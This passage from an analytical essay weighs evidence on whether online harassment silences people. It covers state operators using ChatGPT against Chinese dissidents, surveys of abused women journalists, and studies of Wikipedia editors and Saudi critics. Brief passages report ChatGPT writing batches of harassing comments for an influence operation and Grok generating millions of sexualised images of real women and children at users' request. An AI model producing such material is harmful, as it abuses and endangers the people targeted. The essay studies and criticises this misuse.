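The website and the Takaichi hashtag are the best evidence that the user knew about real operations, because both names are unusual and OpenAI found them where the user's reports suggested they would be. The website belonged to a network that researchers call Spamouflage. In 2023 Meta said it had found "links to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" behind the network, according to The Record. One X account also links the harassment of dissidents to the campaign against Takaichi. In January 2025 it replied nine times to a single post by a well-known dissident, insulting him and a human-rights group. It then posted nothing until November, when it began posting the hashtag.

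None of this confirms that the harassment achieved what the user said it did. Hui Bo's account was restricted, but only X could say whether false complaints were the cause. X might have restricted the account without them. Human Rights in China's *Evaluating X* (2025) found that the platform consistently enforces its rules sometimes too little and sometimes too much, which affects Chinese speakers abroad. The restriction was also fairly mild. Visitors could click past a notice to see Hui's posts, and he was still active at the end of November.

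The lookalike accounts probably mattered as much as the notice. Somebody created five accounts resembling Hui's on Bluesky, a rival to X, on a single day in December 2024. The user explained that such accounts were meant to be on the platform before the dissidents joined. Badiucao, a Chinese-Australian artist who has found several impostors on X, told New Lines Magazine that he thinks one of their aims is to stop people from following him and seeing what he really says.

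Jie Lijian is alive and kept speaking out. *Recent incidents raise concerns of escalating CCP transnational repression* (Fu, 2026) reports that he sued the Chinese government in an American federal court in July 2026, and that less than a week later three men beat him in New York, leaving him unconscious for more than two days. Fu, who runs ChinaAid, a Christian group that campaigns against the Chinese government's religious policies, acknowledges that nobody has established who was responsible for the attack. Online harassment can frighten people because they think violence like this might follow.

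The harassment may silence other people even though Hui and Jie are still talking. Dissidents like them, with an established following and years of experience, have already decided to accept the risk. An investigator would find almost no trace of someone who closed a small account after a week of threats, and none of someone who never opened one.

### Police calls to Li Ying's followers

That X account's target in January 2025 was the dissident Li Ying, who posts as "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher". He was a painter living in Italy when protests against China's Covid restrictions broke out in November 2022. People in China sent him videos and eyewitness accounts that censors would have deleted at home, and he posted them on Twitter. The ChatGPT user described efforts to harass him, but the fullest account is Li's own, in Safeguard Defenders' *Teacher Li*. The same X account also insulted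 Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group, so the group is not a neutral observer, and much of the story rests on Li's word.

Li says state security officers first visited his parents on 28 November 2022, the day anonymous accounts first revealed his identity. Officials then came every day until mid-December. They told his parents to make him delete his account and return to China, and threatened to block their pensions if he didn't. For a time, two or more officials turned up at the house after each of his posts. In April 2023 he found that his Chinese bank cards and payment accounts no longer worked. Strangers published his address and photographs of his passport, and he began to move house often.

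Li kept posting, but over the winter of 2023–24 more than a hundred followers in China told him that the police had questioned them and urged them to unfollow him. In one conversation that Li obtained, an officer warned a follower of possible future punishment and said the authorities might see them as a supporter. On 25 February 2024 Li passed the warning on to all his followers, and within a couple of days he had lost about 200,000 of them.

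This is the clearest sign of a chilling effect in the case. The followers left after learning that following Li could bring a call from the police, and presumably had not changed their minds about him overnight. Most had probably never had such a call, since only about a hundred people had told Li they got one. That is roughly 2,000 departures for each reported call, although many people who got a call may not have told him.

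But the effect may not have lasted. Li had 1.4 million followers in December 2023, before the police calls became widespread, and 1.8 million by November 2024, according to ARTICLE 19's *China* (2024). The totals don't show whether the people who left in February came back or whether new followers outside China replaced them. It is also hard to separate the effect of the calls from the effect of Li's warning, which spread news of the calls far beyond the people the police had reached. Li himself had long avoided telling his full story because he did not want to add to the climate of fear.

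The police produced this effect by telephone. The online abuse seems to have contributed less, despite its volume. Li wrote that he woke each morning to hundreds of replies from bots, with insults and rumours about his parents and, later, pornographic drawings of them. As a test, he added Xi Jinping's name and picture to his posts, and the bots began to praise him instead. The accounts were apparently reacting to keywords rather than to the meaning of the posts.

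### The same methods before chatbots

American prosecutors had described much of this before Chinese police could have made much use of language models. In April 2023 they charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, with harassing Chinese nationals in the New York area and elsewhere in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a Beijing task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group. Prosecutors alleged that the group created thousands of false identities on social media, spread official propaganda, sent death threats to a well-known critic of the government, and disrupted dissidents' video meetings with threats, screaming and loud music. All 34 remained at large, and no court has tested the charges. An announcement reproduced by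 Lawfare also covers a second case, in which prosecutors accused Chinese officials of working with employees of an American telecommunications company to remove dissidents from its platform. The two cases had 44 defendants in total.

The group relied on people, who worked around the clock in shifts of four to ten officers, according to an FBI affidavit reported by SC Media. New members got written instructions for creating and maintaining fake accounts, and Stars and Stripes (2023) gave examples of American identities the group had invented as early as 2016. One officer allegedly posted about a single critic 120 times. The group also targeted dissidents' relatives in China, and authorities put one dissident's father under house arrest. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rejected the accusation of transnational repression as American "manipulation of facts".

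Its posts may have drawn no more attention than those in the 2026 case. Stars and Stripes reported that some of the surviving accounts appeared to have very few followers and little engagement, and one that had abused an American social media executive with antisemitic messages had none.

Chinese police may have spent close to a decade producing material that few people read. They may persist because the material wears down the people who receive it, an effect that follower counts don't measure. Officers may also have targets to meet. Prosecutors alleged that the 912 group tracked its members' performance and rewarded those who ran several false identities without being caught, and the ChatGPT user spent a lot of time on progress reports. Both explanations could be true, and distinguishing them would require evidence from the dissidents.

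### How much AI added

In the February case, ChatGPT saved an official some time editing paperwork, much as Claude did for the Iranian propagandists in DiResta's account. OpenAI's investigators did not think ChatGPT had produced the posts they found online. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a different case, in which Chinese users generated posts in bulk with ChatGPT and also used it to draft their internal performance reviews.

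The models the operators ran themselves could have mattered more. According to the user, the teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, write posts and keep internal records. But the timing suggests that they could work without AI. The fake obituary for Jie Lijian appeared in August 2023, and OpenAI had traced the website with dissidents' personal details by early 2024, before Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The operators may have used earlier models, but OpenAI published no evidence that they did.

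The later material shows a few signs of AI use. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons about Takaichi as AI-generated. The user also suggested that some false complaints included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. This may be a more valuable use of AI, because convincing forgeries are tedious to make by hand and busy moderators have little time to examine them.

*Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which defends Li and other exiles, goes further and treats OpenAI's findings as confirmation that the Communist Party has been using AI to carry out cyberattacks and harassment. The findings are good evidence that police harass dissidents and have at least tried out AI, but weak evidence that AI makes the harassment effective. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* fits the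 evidence better. It concludes that in most cases such groups use AI in limited ways to amplify what they were already doing.

The size of the workforce supports the same conclusion. Roberts's point about the limits of officials' attention still partly holds, because a province that needs 300 operators has not yet automated the work. AI might still let each operator handle more targets, but neither the 2023 charges nor OpenAI's findings give the number of targets per officer, which would show whether this has happened.

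Operators still kept trying American models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two more groups of accounts that the company had banned. One probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. The group's main project was to persuade Americans that data centres were raising their electricity bills, but it also asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying and for short insults to post at his team's account. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him.

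ChatGPT did not refuse every request. The other group used it to generate large batches of short comments in Chinese, some of them designed to harass dissidents, although OpenAI did not publish their wording. OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The scale does not measure how any dissidents who received the comments reacted. OpenAI also had a stake in the matter, because some accounts in the same network had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

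Members of this second group also asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information from the social media accounts of "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. Chinese police could already connect foreign accounts to real people. Safeguard Defenders mentions an old leaked list that matched well over 20,000 critical accounts with their owners' personal details. If a system kept a list like that up to date, officers would know whom to phone. In Li's case, phone calls drove people away, rather than the hundreds of abusive replies he received each day.

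## Surveys of women journalists and activists under online attack

The user of the ChatGPT account claimed that harassment had made some dissidents give up, but OpenAI did not name the dissidents, so researchers could not ask them whether this was true. Researchers can survey other people who receive a lot of online abuse. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 641 women in 119 countries who work as journalists, activists, writers or influencers. Of these, 41% said they self-censor on social media because of online violence, and 19% said they do so at work.

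UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned the survey in partnership with UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ). The researchers use "online violence" broadly, to include insults, threats, surveillance, the publication of private details and fake sexual images.

### How the researchers found the women

The survey ran from 27 August to 13 November 2025 in five languages. The researchers looked for people with relevant experience (purposive sampling) and had contacts pass the survey on to others (snowballing). They distributed it through trusted organisations, including press safety and gender equality groups, to keep out fake responses. The published results don't show how many women received the survey and didn't respond, and Posetti and colleagues say the results are "not generalizable".

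The survey produced 1,588 valid responses, but the researchers analysed only the 874 from people who answered all the key questions. These people included 210 men, but the researchers have not published the men's rate of self-censorship, so the survey can't show whether women hold back more than men in the same jobs. People with little abuse to report may have been more likely to quit the survey partway through.

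To measure self-censorship, the researchers asked respondents how they had reacted to online violence against them and let them tick all the reactions that applied. The options included "I self-censor on social media" and "I self-censor at work". These options did not record how much a respondent self-censored, so a woman who once deleted a joke could tick the same box as a woman who has stopped reporting on organised crime.

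The table breaks the answers down by profession. The figures for AI-assisted abuse come from *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same survey. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio of a person, usually made with AI.

| | Journalists and media workers | Human rights defenders and activists | Writers and other public communicators |
|---|---|---|---|
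| Self-censor on social media | 45.3% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| Self-censor at work | 21.7% | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| Have experienced AI-assisted abuse | 19.4% | 28.2% | 30.3% |
| Have been targets of deepfakes or manipulated images | 4.5% | 8.4% | 9.7% |

All three groups are above the overall 41% for social media. This is possible because women who chose more than one profession count in each group they chose. These women probably self-censor more often than the rest.

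The percentages also seem to include women who had not been attacked. About 70% of the women said they had experienced online violence in their work. If only those women reported self-censoring on social media, about 59% of them do so. But some women who had not been attacked may also self-censor to avoid a first attack, in which case the share among attacked women would be lower.

The women's own accounts show more clearly what self-censorship can involve. An environmental journalist in India said that thousands of forwarded WhatsApp messages had spread the false claim that she was a traitor. Local activists who had seen such posts confronted her relatives, and she and others withdrew from investigative reporting. Her attackers put pressure on her family, as the Chinese police did, but nothing in her account suggests that they needed AI to do it.

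A quarter of the women had reported online violence to the police, and 24% of those, or roughly 40 women, said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves. This could mean leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects in public or taking a less visible job, which is presumably much the same as what the attackers wanted.

### The rise from 30% to 45%

The survey closely followed one that UNESCO and ICFJ ran in 2020. According to ICFJ's *The Chilling*, 1,210 people chose to take part in that earlier survey, and the researchers accepted 901 as valid respondents, 714 of them women. Among these women, 30% said they responded to online violence by self-censoring on social media, 20% said they withdrew from all online interaction, 4% said they quit their jobs and 2% said they left journalism.

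The 2020 survey covered only journalists and media workers, so the researchers compared it with the same professions in 2025, when the figure was 45%. UN Women's press release *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* calls this a "50 per cent increase", which is correct in relative terms but compares two groups of volunteers.

The whole increase could come from differences in who chose to answer each survey. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of every 1,000 women journalists self-censored in both years. If everyone was equally likely to answer the first survey, the result would be 30%. If women who self-censored were twice as likely as the others to answer the second, the result would be 46% (600 of every 1,300 respondents), even though nobody had changed her behaviour.

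Posetti and colleagues found that the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Chance would be unlikely to produce such a large gap between two random samples, but neither sample was random, and the test doesn't correct for who chose to answer. It also treats the two groups as separate, although some women may have answered both times.

The researchers have described that overlap inconsistently. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How Big Tech Unleashed a New Wave of Misogyny Against Journalists* (2026), the lead researcher, Julie Posetti, writes of surveying "this group" in 2020 and repeating the survey five years later. But the 2026 report refers to "two different samples of women journalists", although the researchers invited people from the 2020 survey who had agreed to help with future research. Comparing both sets of answers from women who took part both times would be the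 best test, but the researchers have not published such a comparison.

Even the 30% figure for 2020 is uncertain. The 2026 report gives it as a share of all 714 women surveyed, but ICFJ's *Global Trends in Online Violence Against Women Journalists* gives it as a share of the 73% who had experienced online violence. If the second version is right, the 2020 figure is about 22% of all the women surveyed, and the rise is 23 percentage points instead of 15.

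Some evidence suggests that part of the rise is real. The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence barely changed, from 73% to 75%, so the 2025 survey did not simply attract more women who had been attacked. But the share who linked offline attacks or harassment to online violence rose from 20% to 42%, and the share who had gone to the police rose from 11% to 22%. The abuse may have become more serious, or the second survey may have attracted women with worse experiences. Anyone who answered both surveys also had five more years in which she could experience abuse.

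### Harassment and self-censorship among the general public

A survey that recruits people at random, using what statisticians call a probability sample, can give a better idea of how common self-censorship is in a whole population. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned 4,248 US adults from its regular panel in January 2017, according to The Washington Times (2017). In 2025, Pew described recruiting panel members by picking home addresses at random, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection.

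Fortune (2017) reports that 27% of the adults in Pew's survey had held back from posting something after seeing other people harassed online, and 13% had stopped using an online service for the same reason. Nearly half had taken at least one precaution, such as changing their privacy settings.

The difference between 27% and 41% does not measure the extra burden on women in public life. Pew asked about witnessing harassment and counted anyone who had held back even once, while the women in the 2025 survey described how they react to abuse they experience themselves. The two surveys also covered different countries and were more than eight years apart.

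Pew's result is still useful because it concerns the audience, and it gives some support to Penney and Schneier's argument that what happens to a few people can silence many others. But 30% said they had intervened when someone else was harassed, so seeing an attack can also lead people to speak up. The survey took place almost six years before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI does not explain why people held back.

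Pew Research Center (2021) found that 41% of US adults had experienced online harassment, about the same as in 2017. According to IT-Online, the share who had experienced severe forms, such as physical threats, stalking or sustained harassment, rose from 18% to 25%. The women journalists' answers are similar, with roughly the same amount of abuse overall but more of the worst kinds. This makes a real rise in self-censorship more plausible, but Pew's figures cover only the US and end in September 2020, before most of the period in question.

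### AI-assisted abuse and self-censorship

In the 2025 survey, 23.8% of the 558 women who answered the question said they had experienced abuse that involved AI. The question included the phrase "to the best of your knowledge". Women can often recognise a fake image of themselves, but they usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a threat, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower if some women blamed AI for abuse that people had written.

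Posetti and colleagues have not published a comparison of self-censorship between women who experienced AI-assisted abuse and women who experienced only other kinds, so their survey gives no support to the claim that AI makes abuse more silencing. They already have the data to make this comparison, and they have promised to examine AI-assisted abuse more closely in a later report.

The results by profession don't suggest a strong link between AI-assisted abuse and self-censorship. Writers and other communicators report the most of both, as one would expect if AI-assisted abuse increased self-censorship. But activists report much more AI-assisted abuse than journalists (28.2% against 19.4%) and slightly less self-censorship. Three overlapping groups are too few to settle the question, especially since their jobs differ in many other ways.

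Deepfakes of the women themselves could account for only a small share of the reported self-censorship. About 6% of the women (38) had been targets of deepfakes or manipulated images, while about 260 said they self-censor on social media. Even if all 38 did so, they would make up only about one in seven of the women who self-censor. The 133 women who reported any AI-assisted abuse could make up at most about half.

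Some coverage went well beyond these results. In *'Virtual rape'*, Pascale Davies wrote for Euronews that AI-powered abuse is "pushing women out of public life". The researchers encouraged this reading by introducing their results with a warning about AI tools that simulate sexual assault. Posetti and Williams (2026) declare in *Nudification, 'synthetic' rape... online violence against female journalists is an escalating crisis* that the chilling effect "is verified". The survey shows that many women in these networks say abuse makes them hold back, but not how much of that AI caused.

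### Grok's images and the women who stayed

The survey closed several weeks before the most public case of AI-made sexual abuse. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to remove women's clothes in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. Some of the photographs were of children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Center estimated that there were 3 million images of women and children over 11 days, or about 190 a minute.

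Apps that "nudify" photographs already existed, but their users had to publish the results themselves. Grok made such images easier to make and posted them automatically, often in the comments under a woman's own posts, where she and her followers could see them. This can raise two quantities in the rule for speaking, the chance of an attack and the harm it does.

AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026) reports that users had Grok make increasingly sexual versions of photographs posted by Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University. The originals showed her in gym clothes and a bikini. At first she felt a "desire to hide myself", but she said rage had since largely replaced the fear. She remained active on social media, with more than 34,000 followers on X.

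Dixon's case shows that an attack can make someone want to disappear without making her do so. Other women also spoke out. Jess Davies (2026), in *Grok deepfakes*, recalls three days when women's posts about their anger and dismay filled her feed on X. But journalists mostly hear from women who are still willing to talk in public, so these accounts can't show how many others went quiet.

Some women quit X over Grok, according to an opinion article in The Independent, though it gives no count. Its author writes that she resisted the urge to join them because she refused to let the "predators win". Leaving X is weak evidence of a chilling effect by itself, because a woman may leave out of fear or in protest at the company and then say just as much on another platform.

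The survey contains some direct testimony of withdrawal from public life, but it does not concern Grok. In an account that doesn't mention AI, one journalist and community organiser said that relentless pressure had led her to resign in December 2023, and that she was living on rice porridge because she had no income.

Most of the stronger statements about AI and women's withdrawal are warnings from experts. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026) describes sexualised attacks on prominent women as "designed to" deter them from participation, a claim about the attackers' aims. Human Rights Watch warns in *Alarming Attacks on Women Politicians* (2026) that women in public life face technology-assisted sexual violence with little protection. UN Women says in *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists*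 that online violence "risks driving women out of digital spaces". By contrast, Lea Hellmueller, one of the survey's researchers, told Lacroix, a writer for Hellmueller's university, that online violence already "is pushing women out of public life".

These warnings are reasonable, since someone can now make a humiliating image of a stranger in seconds, and many women were already holding back before that was possible. But these sources document the attacks much better than their effect on whether women keep speaking. None gives a measured rate of withdrawal among women targeted with AI-made images, or compares them with women who received other abuse.

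### Silence that only the speaker knows about

Asking people is often the only way to learn what they decided not to say. A journalist who drops an investigation may publish as many articles as before, but she can tell a researcher what she dropped and why. Someone who posts less may be frightened, busy, bored or tired of the platform, and posting records alone can't show which.

A woman's explanation of why she censored herself may be wrong or incomplete. The 2025 survey asked women how they had reacted to online violence, so the question already named the cause. A journalist in an authoritarian country may censor herself mainly because she fears the police, but still tick the box for self-censorship because strangers abuse her online too. She also can't know for certain what she would have written if nobody had attacked her.

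The survey's 41% is not directly comparable with the one-point shift in Velez and colleagues' covert persuasion experiment, because the experiment had a control group and the survey did not. The 41% counts women who hold back to any degree, including some who might have done so anyway.

Surveys can also miss the people who have withdrawn furthest, because a woman who has left journalism and cut her ties with press organisations is unlikely to receive a survey sent through their networks. Missing these women would make the 41% too low as an estimate for everyone who has worked in these professions. But women with bad experiences may also be more willing to answer, which would make it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

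Researchers could learn more by asking each woman which subjects she had avoided in the past month, what she feared would happen, and whether her opinions had changed. They could ask the same women again a year later and compare those who had been attacked in the meantime with those who had not. Records of a closed account or a long break from posting could confirm some of the answers, but not that the Indian journalist would have pursued a particular investigation if nobody had confronted her relatives.

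## What people do after they are attacked

Researchers can examine records of what people did before and after an attack, instead of asking them why they went quiet. They can then compare any change with the change among similar people who were not attacked.

### Before, after and a matched group

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of users posted 20 times a week before an attack and 14 times a week afterwards. A matched group also posted 20 times a week at the start, received no attack, and posted 18 times a week by the end. The matched users show that posting was falling anyway, perhaps because of a holiday, so researchers subtract their change from the attacked users' change:

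(14 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −4

The difference-in-differences estimate of the attack's effect is a drop of 4 posts a week, or 20% of the baseline. This estimate is valid only if the attacked users' posting would, without the attack, have changed by the same amount as the matched users' posting.

That may not be true, because people often attract attacks when they are unusually active. If the attacked users normally post 14 times a week and the attack came during a busy spell, they would have returned to 14 even without it. A researcher using this method would then wrongly attribute the drop of 4 posts to the attack.

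Some people also move to another platform, so their missing posts may have appeared there. Others keep posting but avoid the subject that got them attacked. A count of their posts would show no effect, even though the attacker had succeeded.

The matched users can also bias the estimate. If they saw the attack and cut their own posting from 20 to 18 out of fear, the true effect on the attacked users is 6 posts. The method would miss a third of that effect and all of the effect on the onlookers.

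### Wikipedia editors after a toxic comment

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) applied this method to Wikipedia editors in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*. The researchers collected 57 million comments from the talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages, covering about 20 years. Messages on an editor's talk page are meant for that editor, so these comments had a clear target. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if software scored it at least 0.8 on any of six scales, which means that about 8 in 10 human raters would probably object to it.

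For each editor who had received a toxic comment, the researchers counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after it. They did the same for a control group of similarly active editors who had received a non-toxic comment. This control group was a sensible choice because both kinds of comment tend to arrive just after someone has been busy editing, so activity in both groups should fall from a similar peak.

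On the English Wikipedia, editors who received a toxic comment lost 1.2 more active days than the control group. The loss ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian edition to 1.9 on the French, and it was statistically significant in all six languages. The software that detected toxic comments may be stricter in some languages than in others, so the figures do not show that French editors are more sensitive than Italian ones.

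The average loss of about one day in 100 combines editors who carried on as before with others who stopped for weeks or left for good. From their first edit to their hundredth, editors were more likely to leave after a toxic comment. Newcomers were especially vulnerable. Those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than other newcomers.

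The evidence about leaving is weaker than the evidence about active days, because Smirnov and colleagues compared edits that drew a toxic comment with all other edits, most of which had probably drawn no comment. A newcomer who is insulted has often made an edit that somebody disliked and may have deleted, and she might leave because of the deletion rather than the insult.

The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with their main result, since a wider quarrel on Wikipedia could cause both the toxic comment and the drop in activity. They titled their preprint *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, but claimed only an association in the published title. Editors' own accounts give some support to the causal claim. In a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians, 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they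 stopped altogether.

Even if toxic comments drive editors away, this may not be a chilling effect. Writing for Wikipedia is a hobby, and someone may give it up because it has become unpleasant, without fearing that anything worse will happen.

### Politicians and journalists

Election candidates have stronger reasons than Wikipedia editors to keep talking. Jana Belschner and Linn Sandberg analysed all 875,028 public Twitter messages between citizens and candidates during Germany's 2021 election campaign. Belschner reports in *Online toxicity and political equality* that candidates who steadily received toxic replies later tweeted less.

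The drop in tweets was largest among right-wing candidates and candidates who posted toxic tweets themselves. Some of the lost tweets may therefore have been abuse of other people, which most readers would not miss. Simply counting lost tweets gives insults the same weight as policy proposals.

Researchers trained software to find misogynistic attacks on women who stood in Brazil's 2022 elections. *Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections* (2024) reports that after a week with many attacks, candidates tweeted less than their own long-run average. Comparing them with that average helps rule out the possibility that they were attacked during a busy spell and then returned to their normal rate. But attacks became more common as the election approached, and candidates probably tweet less once voting is over, so a fair comparison also has to account for the election's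 timing. The Technical University of Munich, which announced the journal version, says the results show how misogyny "silences female candidates", a stronger claim than the finding that they tweeted less the following week.

Politicians who stay on Twitter may also be unusually tolerant of abuse. Jarman, a doctoral researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, found that women were less likely than men to leave office in connection with online hostility, possibly because women who would not tolerate it never ran. Belschner raises a similar possibility about Twitter, where a woman who expects harassment may hold back from the start. A before-and-after comparison would miss her because her activity would not drop.

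The evidence on journalists is harder to use. Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025), in a paper that shares the title *The Chilling* with ICFJ's survey, used software to identify hostile replies to journalists on Twitter and measured how long each journalist waited before posting again. They conclude that journalists waited about a day longer after a heavily attacked post, but elsewhere they describe the wait as slightly shorter. They counted a post as heavily attacked if more than 80% of its replies came from attackers. A post whose only reply was hostile would qualify, so the category may include many posts that hardly anyone noticed. The paper is weak evidence in either direction until someone resolves the contradiction.

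### Saudi critics and the people who watched

An attacker who wants to silence a whole debate needs onlookers to go quiet as well. Penney and Schneier argued, without measuring it, that this had happened in the United States. *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020) measured whether onlookers went quiet in Saudi Arabia, where the punishment was prison.

Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel searched for well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned over their online activity between January 2010 and January 2017. They found 49, of whom 36 still had active Twitter accounts, and 25 of those 36 had left prison by the end of the period. Pan and Siegel compared each person's tweets before the arrest and after release. To check whether the change was a coincidence, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random dates instead of the real ones.

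The former prisoners tweeted less, both in the first month after release and over the first year. Their tweets also became less critical of the regime. Arabic speakers rated the tweets from −1 for criticism of the regime to 1 for support, and the average rose from −0.7 in the month before arrest to 0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year it became negative again, though less so than before arrest. Calls for protest, which had made up about 1.5% of the tweets, almost disappeared.

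One liberal activist had defended the Arab Spring revolutions before his arrest. After his release, he praised a television interview with Prince Mohammed bin Salman. This fits Penney's view that frightened people often say something acceptable instead of falling silent. These figures may understate how much prison silenced people, because anyone who deleted their account afterwards would be missing from the sample.

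Other people reacted differently. Pan and Siegel found that Saudis who had retweeted, mentioned or replied to the prisoners engaged with them as much after the arrests as before. In a sample of about 30,000 of these Saudis, political tweets became more critical of the regime, although not every increase was statistically clear. Google searches for the prisoners' names jumped after the arrests and then returned to normal. The researchers also identified 14 similar critics who had stayed free. These critics tweeted as often as before, and in the first month their tweets were no less critical.

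The evidence for what Pan and Siegel call a backlash among followers is weaker than the evidence that prison changed the prisoners, because their sample of followers included only people who had engaged with a prisoner both before and after the arrest. This excluded anyone whom the arrest frightened into never mentioning the prisoner again. About 13% of all the users who engaged with the prisoners did so only before the arrests, and nobody knows how many of them stopped out of fear and how many lost interest.

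Their finding that overall engagement did not fall is better supported, because it held when they counted only people who had engaged before the arrests. Retweets per tweet also rose from 13 in the year before arrest to 60 in the year after release. But Twitter was becoming more popular in the Arab world during part of this period, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

The onlookers may have stayed vocal because the arrests did little to change their estimate of their own risk, which is p in the rule for deciding whether to speak. An ordinary follower was one of a huge number of people, so the arrest of a famous cleric gave her little reason to expect to be arrested herself. The 14 prominent critics already knew that the government could imprison them at any time, and some had left the country.

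Li Ying's followers in China, by contrast, learned something new about their own risk when police began phoning some of them, and many unfollowed him. Pan and Siegel expected backlash to be less likely where a government makes examples of ordinary users. Their data end before Saudi Arabia began larger, less selective waves of arrests in 2017, which may have frightened people whom the earlier arrests did not.

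Two newer results concern people who see politicians attacked. In a Danish experiment with 2,000 participants, researchers showed people examples of online abuse of politicians. *Exposure to online abuse of politicians does not scare citizens away* reports no clear drop in willingness to take part in politics, among women or men, and some signs that the abuse could mobilise onlookers. But the University of Basel's *Online abuse pushes women out of politics* (2025) reports that sexist harassment online discourages young women from getting involved. Personal risk could explain the difference, because a young woman considering a political career might expect the same treatment, while a Danish voter has little reason to think that the people abusing a minister will abuse her too.

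### Hiding hostile posts from readers

Because researchers can't randomly assign people to receive abuse, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) randomly removed it instead in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, and asked them to install a browser extension described only as something that might improve their experience of social media.

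For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants, while the other 351 saw everything as usual. It hid anything that at least 3 in 10 human raters would probably call toxic, which was about 7% of the content the platforms would otherwise have shown.

The table shows the effect of hiding this material. Items served are the posts and comments a platform tried to show, including those the extension hid.

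| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | 1.3 minutes less | No clear change | 0.6 minutes less |
| Items served per day | 16.5 fewer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Comment sections opened per day | 0.6 fewer | 0.6 fewer | Not reported |
| Reactions and posts per day | 0.5 fewer (weak evidence) | No clear change | 0.2 more (weak evidence) |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | 30% lower | 25% lower | No clear change |

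People read less when the hostile material disappeared, especially on Facebook, where items served fell by 23%. The reason may be curiosity, which is how Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in the May 2026 revision of the work, explain the result of a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments.

The results for posting matter more for chilling effects. The raters who trained the software were told to look for comments likely to make someone leave a discussion or "give up on sharing your perspective". If such comments were keeping onlookers quiet, people should have posted more once the extension hid the comments. Posting did not clearly increase on Facebook or Twitter, and the slight increase on YouTube could easily be chance. Participants posted about 0.9 fewer tweets a day from their phones,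 where the extension did not work, compared with an average of 2.8.

This is evidence that everyday hostility does not silence most people who see it. It is much weaker evidence about people under attack, because most of the hidden material was presumably aimed at somebody else. The experiment also left out anyone abuse had already driven off Twitter, because they would not have seen the advertisement. The figures for posting on the three sites include likes and other reactions, which could hide a small change in what people wrote.

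The effects on reading are not certain either. The overall effect on engagement is only weakly significant in a more cautious calculation that treats one person's data from different days as related.

When the toxic material disappeared, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly other social media. This is close to the time they gave up on Facebook and YouTube combined, so anyone who measured only those two platforms would have thought people were spending less time online.

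Smirnov and colleagues found less activity after toxic comments, while Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found more activity around toxic content. Both results can be right, because the Wikipedia editors in the first study were the targets, while the participants in the second study's experiment were mostly the audience. An attack could drive one person off a platform and draw a hundred others into the comments to watch or join in. Total activity would rise, and an investigator who looked only at that total would miss that someone had stopped posting.

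Participants' own posts became less toxic, which suggests that people pick up some of their hostility from what they read. An attacker may therefore not have to write all the abuse.

### Applying the results to AI-generated attacks

All of these studies concern people harassing other people, or a state imprisoning its critics. The data from the Wikipedia, Saudi and browser-extension studies all end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and none of the researchers tested whether people respond the same way to attacks written by AI. Their results apply to such attacks only under certain conditions.

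One condition is that the target reacts to hostility from a machine much as she would to hostility from a person. A Wikipedia editor who is insulted may have to work with the person who insulted her, who can undo her edits, and she may also mind being disliked. Neither concern applies much if she knows the insult came from a program. But she may be unable to tell whether a person or a program wrote it, and a message that includes her home address is alarming either way, because a person could act on it. Researchers could ethically test reactions to mild hostility by showing volunteers the same rude comment, telling some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, and comparing what they go on to write.

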